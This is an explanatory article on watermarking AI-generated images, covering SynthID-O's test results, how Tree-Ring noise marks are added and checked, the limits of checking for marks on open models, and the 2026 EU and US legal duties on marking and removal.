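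SynthID adds its mark after the image is generated and doesn't use the generator's internal features. Google's researchers chose this approach so that one detector would work for every present and future model. A mark built into the generation process would tie the detector to a particular generator. The researchers also expect checks to outnumber generated images by orders of magnitude, so each check has to take little compute.

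They tested SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs with 30 kinds of alteration. They set each threshold to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures, averaged over the strongest alterations. The table gives the percentage of marked pictures detected, using midpoints where the paper reports a range.

| Watermark | All alterations, random strength | All alterations, strongest | Quality changes such as compression, strongest | Geometric changes such as cropping, strongest |
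|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-O | Over 99.9 | 99.7 | Over 99.9 | Over 99.9 |
| WAM | 90.6 | 83.4 | 99.4 | 76.0 |
| VideoSeal 1.0 | 88.8 | 76.8 | Over 99.9 | 51.7 |
| StegaStamp | 72.5 | 66.7 | 100 | 15.6 |
| InvisMark | 70.2 | 60.3 | 76.5 | 50.1 |

Compression hardly affects most of these marks, but several fail after cropping, rotation and similar changes. SynthID-O's lowest detection rate was 98.1%, for combinations of alterations at full strength. People who looked for visible faults also found that SynthID-O added fewer than any competing method.

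These results are far better than those of any detector on news pictures. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about nine in ten flagged images would actually carry the mark, even if only 1% of all images did. However, Google was testing its own product, and although it is an outside tester of the other watermarks, it has a commercial interest in the comparison. The table also covers only ordinary alterations, not deliberate attempts to remove the mark. Wu and colleagues cite MarkNull, a method presented in August 2026 that removes watermarks by changing an image's latent.

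### A watermark in the starting noise

The third kind of mark does depend on the generator's internals. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* (2023) introduced the idea for diffusion models. For Stable Diffusion, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw ordinary random noise for the latent.
2. Take one of the latent's four layers of values and convert it to frequencies.
3. Within a circle of radius 10 around the slowest waves, replace the values with a secret key. The key has the same value all the way along each ring.
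4. Convert the layer back and generate a picture from this noise in the usual way.
5. To check a suspect picture later, encode it and use DDIM inversion to estimate its starting noise.
6. Convert the same layer of the estimate to frequencies and compare the values inside the circle with the key.

The checker doesn't need the prompt. *Tree-Ring Watermarks* reports that inversion recovers the noise well enough without it.

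**The test.** The checker has to work out how closely the noise recovered from an unmarked picture would match the key by chance. *METR* (2024), which adapts the method to carry many different messages, describes the check as a test of whether the recovered noise departs from a normal distribution. If the key's values are kᵢ and the recovered ones are yᵢ, the mismatch is

η = (1/σ²) · Σ (kᵢ − yᵢ)²

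where σ² is the variance of ordinary noise. A small η means a close match. Without a mark, η follows a noncentral chi-squared distribution, which has

mean = n + λ, variance = 2(n + 2λ), with λ = (1/σ²) · Σ kᵢ²

where n is the number of independent values.

A circle of radius 10 contains roughly 300 independent values. Suppose σ² is 1 and the key's values have an average square of 1, so λ is 300. For an unmarked picture, η should be about 600, with a standard deviation of √1,800, or about 42. Two suspect pictures might give these results:

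| | Average squared mismatch | η | Chance that an unmarked picture matches as closely |
|---|---|---|---|
| First picture | 1.97 | 590 | About 41% |
| Second picture | 1.50 | 450 | About 1 in 15,000 |

The first picture gives no reason to suspect a mark. The second almost certainly has one. Its recovered values still differ greatly from the key, but a modest similarity is enough when it is spread over 300 values. To keep false alarms at 0.1%, the checker would flag pictures with an η below about 476.

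Checking for a Tree-Ring mark doesn't require labelled images, as FRIDA does, because the company knows exactly which mark it added. The company can also calculate the false-positive rate in advance instead of estimating it from a collection of photographs. The calculation assumes that the noise recovered from real photographs behaves like ordinary noise, so the company should still check the rate on real photographs.

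**How well it survives.** *Invisible Watermarks* (2024) repeated the Tree-Ring experiment independently, with the same radius and guidance weight. On unaltered pictures, the AUC was 1.000 and recall was 99.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The results on altered pictures were worse than the original ones:

| | AUC in the original study | AUC in the repeat |
|---|---|---|
| After blurring | 0.999 | 0.965 |
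| After rotation | 0.935 | 0.463 |

An AUC of 0.463 is no better than guessing, and changing the model version, the sampler and the position of the mark didn't help. The ring is in the noise, which the checker can only recover through the denoiser, and a denoiser trained on upright pictures probably doesn't turn a rotated picture into rotated noise. If it did, the ring should survive, because rotating a picture rotates its frequencies too, and a ring looks the same after rotation. *Invisible Watermarks* likewise concludes that the method depends heavily on recovering something close to the original latent.

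Newer generators need a different inversion. *Detection Limits and Statistical Separability of Tree Ring Watermarks* (2025) applies the method to rectified-flow models, a kind of flow-matching generator. If v is the estimated velocity, t the noisier time and s the cleaner one, a backward step is

zₜ = zₛ − (s − t) · v(zₜ, t, c)

The unknown zₜ is on both sides of the formula, so the program has to guess it and then improve the guess. Suppose zₛ is 0.25, the step is 0.1, and the velocity is 1.5 − 0.5 · zₜ. Using 0.25 as the first guess for zₜ gives 0.1125. Putting that back into the formula gives 0.1056, and doing so again gives 0.1053, which is correct to four decimal places. Simple inversion would stop at 0.1125, and its errors can build up over many steps.

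The main practical drawback is that only someone with both the key and the generator can run the check. Publishing the key would let anyone test a picture, but it would help forgers put the mark on their own pictures.

### Who marks images, and who can check

Google said in May 2026 that SynthID was on more than 100 billion images and videos (Tarre, 2026, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome*). OpenAI began attaching Content Credentials to its images in 2024 and added SynthID in May 2026. Images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its programming interface now normally carry both. The two complement each other because Content Credentials metadata holds more detail and the SynthID watermark is more likely to survive. The Korean company Kakao and the audio company ElevenLabs are also adopting SynthID, Search Engine Journal reports.

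Anyone can check for these marks. Google offers checks in its Gemini app, search engine and Chrome browser, and OpenAI has a public page for uploading a file. Meta has released a research demo that identifies images made with Meta AI, according to Reinisch's *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (2026).

The checks have already helped fact-checkers. OpenAI's tool identified the picture of the elderly couple in Paris as made with OpenAI software, and Wu and colleagues describe how Google's tool helped expose a hoax photograph of a hospitalised US senator. Unlike a detector's score, a positive result also shows which company's software was involved. But it may not mean that the scene is synthetic, since a genuine photograph that was only brightened with ChatGPT could presumably test positive too.

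This makes local edits a particular problem. If the White House had used a generator that marks its output when it added the tears to the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong, the mark could have shown that AI software processed the file, but not which part it changed. Content Credentials can list edits, and some newer watermarks, including WAM, can show which areas of a picture carry the mark. Gowal and colleagues say that partly marked content needs more work.

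Each company's tool also generally looks only for its own marks. OpenAI's isn't designed to identify images from other services, so a fact-checker who doesn't know an image's source has to try one tool after another.

### Why a missing mark proves little

If OpenAI's tool finds no mark, it doesn't report whether the image came from OpenAI. OpenAI explains that the image may be older than the marks or come from a product that doesn't add them. A platform may have removed the metadata, and heavy compression, cropping or noise may have damaged the watermark. The image may also have come from another company's generator.

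Suppose a picture desk checks 1,000 suspect images, half of them synthetic. If 60% of the synthetic ones come from generators that add a mark, and the mark survives in 90% of those, the desk finds 270. That leaves 230 synthetic images and 500 photographs with no detectable mark, so a picture without one still has a 32% chance of being synthetic, compared with 50% before the check. The detection rates in Google's test don't account for synthetic images that never had a mark, because every picture SynthID-O was supposed to find had been marked.

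Wider adoption of marks would help mostly with images from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. A person who wants a deepfake to pass as a photograph has a good reason to choose a generator that leaves no mark, so marks can't replace detectors that examine the finished picture. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a comparison of deepfake detectors, concludes that such detectors are the only recourse for unmarked images, though this overlooks evidence from outside the file.

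**Open models.** Downloadable generators are the largest gap, because whoever runs one decides whether to mark its images. If a separate program adds the watermark, as with Stability AI's, the user can leave it out as easily as they could leave out a monitor. A Tree-Ring mark is just as easy to avoid, because the user can start from ordinary noise instead.

A developer could train the mark into the weights, so that every picture carries it by default. The first draft of the EU's code of practice suggested this for open models, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. This would mark images from people who download a model and use it unchanged, who may be most users, but a determined user could still remove the mark. For example, a mark trained into the decoder of a latent diffusion model disappears if the user substitutes an unmarked decoder that accepts the same latents. The decoders of Stable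 Diffusion 1.4 and 2 are interchangeable in this way. Gowal and colleagues list better security for open models among the problems still to solve.

### Legal duties in December 2026

**European Union.** Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies that provide generators must mark their output in a form that software can read, and make it detectable as AI-generated. Organisations that use generators must disclose deepfakes, which the law defines as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. People who make deepfakes in a purely personal, non-professional capacity don't have to disclose them.

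An amendment published in July postponed part of the marking duty until 2 December for systems already on the market before 2 August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That deadline has passed, so older generators have to mark their images too. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL says fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

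A voluntary code of practice describes how companies can comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, summarises its main requirements for providers:

- They add both signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the metadata requirements.
- They keep existing metadata, where feasible, when a user uploads a marked picture for editing.
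- They let the public check for their marks free of charge.
- By 2 February 2027, they make their detection systems work together, so that a fact-checker no longer has to try each company's tool in turn.

On 18 November, the European Commission listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs, which makes Flux. The list doesn't include Midjourney, xAI, Alibaba or ByteDance. These four companies may still mark their images, because the legal duty applies whether or not a company signs, and China has had its own rules on visible and hidden labels since September 2025. But a company that doesn't sign has to show regulators that its own method is adequate.

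The same amendment added a ban, in force since 2 December, on some systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for that purpose and, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), systems that foreseeably and repeatably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. A watermark wouldn't satisfy this rule, which concerns whether the system can make the image.

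California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, seven months later than planned. It requires providers of publicly accessible generators with more than a million monthly visitors or users to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free tool for checking whether their system made or altered a file. From 1 January 2027, amendments to the act will also require large online platforms to detect provenance data in the content they carry. LexBlog reports that the amendments also cover distributors of generators' source code and makers of cameras and other recording devices. The law could therefore apply to some sites that host open models, but it can't ensure that a copy someone has already downloaded and altered will mark its output.

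**United States.** The federal Take It Down Act covers publication and removal, not marking or detection. It criminalizes knowingly publishing intimate images of people, authentic or synthetic, without their consent (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, 2026). Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) gives the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

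The person depicted doesn't have to prove that AI made the picture, so removal doesn't require a detector's score or a watermark. Platforms must also remove what the FTC (2026), the federal agency that enforces the removal rules, calls "known identical copies". A new picture of the same person from the same generator would not be an identical copy, so the victim would probably have to make another request. The law doesn't cover pictures of a fake arrest or false tears, however damaging.
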